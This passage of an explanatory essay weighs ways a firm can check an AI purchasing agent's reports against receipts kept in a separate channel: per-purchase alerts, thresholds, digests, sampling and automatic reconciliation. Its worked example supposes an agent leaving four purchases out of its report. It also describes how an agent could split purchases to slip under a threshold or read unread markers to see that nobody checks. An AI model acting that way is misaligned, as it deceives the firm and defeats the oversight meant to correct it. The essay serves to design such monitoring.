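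A bank customer may get a few overdraft alerts a year, but a doctor may see several warnings in a morning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers a hospital where software raised 7,098 warnings about possible drug interactions and staff overrode 92% of them. A doctor who overrides a warning may still have read it. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the warning may have been a duplicate or the doctor may have had a good reason to go ahead.

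Override rates can also be low. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that physicians in Saudi Arabia overrode only 22 to 29% of 46,212 medication alerts, depending on the type of visit. The number of alerts may explain part of the difference between hospitals. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. If the decline continued at that rate, five more alerts would reduce acceptance to about a sixth of its initial level.

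NIST changed its login rules because of a similar problem. Some systems used to show a code on both the computer and the phone, and asked the person to press "approve" if the two matched. Attackers sent request after request until people approved one to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts this method, and requires the person to copy the code from one device to the other. A firm could do something similar for important purchases. A bookkeeper who sees the bank's figure and the agent's figure side by side can click "matches" without reading either. Instead, the bookkeeper would type in the amount from the bank's alert before seeing the amount in the agent's report, and a program would compare the two.

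### Notifying a firm of 200 purchases a month

Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a month for a larger firm. Of these, 180 cost less than 100 euros and 20 cost more. Five of the 200 are problems, and together they cost 740 euros. The agent leaves four of them out of its report, three for 30 euros each and one for 400 euros. The fifth is a 250-euro purchase that the agent reports accurately but that nobody at the firm wanted. Receipts for all 200 purchases reach a channel that the agent can't touch.

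The firm has to decide which of these receipts a bookkeeper should see. The table compares five designs. The shares in the third column are invented, but they follow the evidence that people generally pay less attention when messages are frequent and mostly harmless. The table also assumes that a bookkeeper who checks a problem purchase will recognise the problem, which is optimistic given the results of the login experiment.

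| Design | Messages a month | Share the bookkeeper checks | Problems found, of 5 | Value found, of €740 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message for every purchase | 200 | 10% | 0.5 | €74 |
| A message for purchases above €100 | 20 | 80% | 1.6 | €520 |
| A daily digest | 30 | 30% | 1.5 | €222 |
| A random sample of ten purchases | 10 | 90% | 0.2 | €33 |
| Automatic reconciliation, with a message only on a mismatch | 10 | 90% | 3.6 | €441 |

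*A message for every purchase* finds as many problems as reconciliation only if the bookkeeper checks 72% of the messages, or 144 a month. Few people seem to want that much mail. In the login experiment, only 9% of participants wanted a notice of every login, while 66% wanted one after suspicious activity. Individual messages work better for an agent that makes five purchases a month. They also arrive sooner, when the firm may still be able to cancel the order.

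*A value threshold* catches the problems that account for the most money in this example, because both expensive ones are above it. It cannot catch the three small ones, and an agent could get around it by splitting a large purchase, as with bank alerts. The firm can make this harder by counting the total paid to each supplier over a week, so that four purchases of 30 euros from one shop trigger a message.

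*A daily digest* covers everything, but the bookkeeper has to read about seven lines a day, almost all of them harmless. A daily list arrives while the firm can still act, so the FCA's finding about annual summaries isn't a strong argument against it. Because it comes every day, the bookkeeper may also notice when it stops.

*A random sample* of ten purchases has about a 23% chance of including at least one of the month's five problems. If problems continue at the same rate, monthly samples have about a 96% chance of including at least one over a year. Sampling can therefore show the firm, with little work, whether it has a recurring problem. The firm must draw the sample from the receipts because the agent's report may leave purchases out.

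*Automatic reconciliation* compares all 200 receipts with the report, so it catches small omissions as well as large ones. The ten messages in the table cover the four omitted purchases and six harmless mismatches, such as a late delivery charge. Reconciliation can't find the unwanted purchase, because its receipt matches the report. To catch it, the program would also need a list of what the firm had authorised.

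How well reconciliation works depends heavily on the number of false alarms. In Dai and colleagues' early test, about a third of the unaltered logs set off false alarms. At that rate, the firm would get about 63 false alarms among its 196 correctly reported purchases, and the bookkeeper would probably stop checking nine out of ten. The firm should therefore review the harmless mismatches after the first month or two and adjust the rules.

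Reconciliation can also fail silently. If the program crashes, the bookkeeper gets no messages, just as in a month without mismatches. If the program normally sent a weekly line such as "50 receipts compared, no mismatches", somebody expecting it would notice when it didn't arrive. The firm could also plant one fake mismatch a month. If the bookkeeper doesn't respond to it, either the program or the bookkeeper has stopped checking.

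For this firm, the best choice is probably to combine reconciliation with messages for purchases above 100 euros, or about 30 messages a month. If the bookkeeper stayed as attentive as the table assumes, the combination would catch about 4.5 of the five problems, worth about 670 euros.

Figures on identity theft also suggest that a firm should use both software and people. In *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, a US government survey (Harrell and Thompson, 2023), 27% of victims whose existing account was misused found out when a bank or other financial institution contacted them about suspicious activity. Another 21% noticed fraudulent charges themselves, and 10% noticed missing money. The survey includes only thefts that victims discovered, so it can't show how many both the institutions and the victims missed.

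A message should also tell the bookkeeper what to do. NIST requires account notices to include clear instructions and contact details in case the recipient denies taking the action. The login experiment shows that instructions may not be enough, so the firm could also have the software act automatically, for example by blocking further payments to a supplier after a mismatch above 100 euros until someone responds. This would sometimes hold up a legitimate order, but it would protect the firm while the bookkeeper was on holiday.

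### What an unread receipt is still worth

Someone who favours a separate channel could reply that the firm can look up a receipt if a dispute arises, so it doesn't need to read every one on arrival. They could add that an agent that knows the receipts exist may report more honestly. Both arguments have some force, but they depend on different things.

A receipt's value in a later dispute depends on whether the firm has kept it. Suppose the agent pays a supplier 1,200 euros twice in September, and the firm discovers in December that its accounts don't add up. If the firm still has the second receipt, it can show the supplier exactly when the payment arrived and ask for the money back, even if the agent never knew about the receipt and nobody opened it in September.

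The receipt loses this value once it is deleted. Bird's *Agent Mailboxes* describes a mailbox that keeps messages for 30 days, as a free Nylas account does, so the September receipt would be gone well before December. The firm should copy receipts to a store that keeps them for at least as long as the firm could have a dispute with a supplier, its bank or the tax authorities.

Keeping receipts also doesn't give anyone a reason to read them, and an overpaid supplier may never mention the mistake. In the identity theft survey, only about 3% of victims whose existing accounts were misused found out from a bill or an enquiry about an unpaid bill. A firm that opens its receipts only when someone complains will miss many of the payments it most needs to find.

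Deterrence depends on whether the agent expects a check, so a firm that secretly checked every receipt would catch omissions without deterring any. Suppose an agent caught hiding a purchase loses 20 times what it would have gained. It would do better to report honestly if it expected the firm to check more than 5% of purchases, which is just over ten in 200. The random sample in the table finds only 0.2 problems a month, but a slightly larger sample could in theory prevent all four omissions if the agent knew about it.

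This reasoning fits a clerk who fears dismissal better than it fits a language model. It's unclear what an AI agent loses when the firm catches it, or whether the agent takes that into account. Deterrence also can't prevent an honest mistake, and most of the false reports researchers have measured so far look like mistakes or careless omissions. Telling an agent that someone will compare its report with the receipts might still help if it leads the agent to check its own work first. A firm could test this by giving the warning before a random half of its agent's tasks and comparing error rates.

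Deterrence also depends partly on how long the firm keeps receipts. If an agent knows that the firm reviews receipts every quarter but deletes them after 30 days, it has little reason to expect trouble over a purchase made early in the quarter. Keeping the channels separate matters too, because an agent that can look into the accounts inbox may see from the unread markers that nobody has opened a receipt since March.
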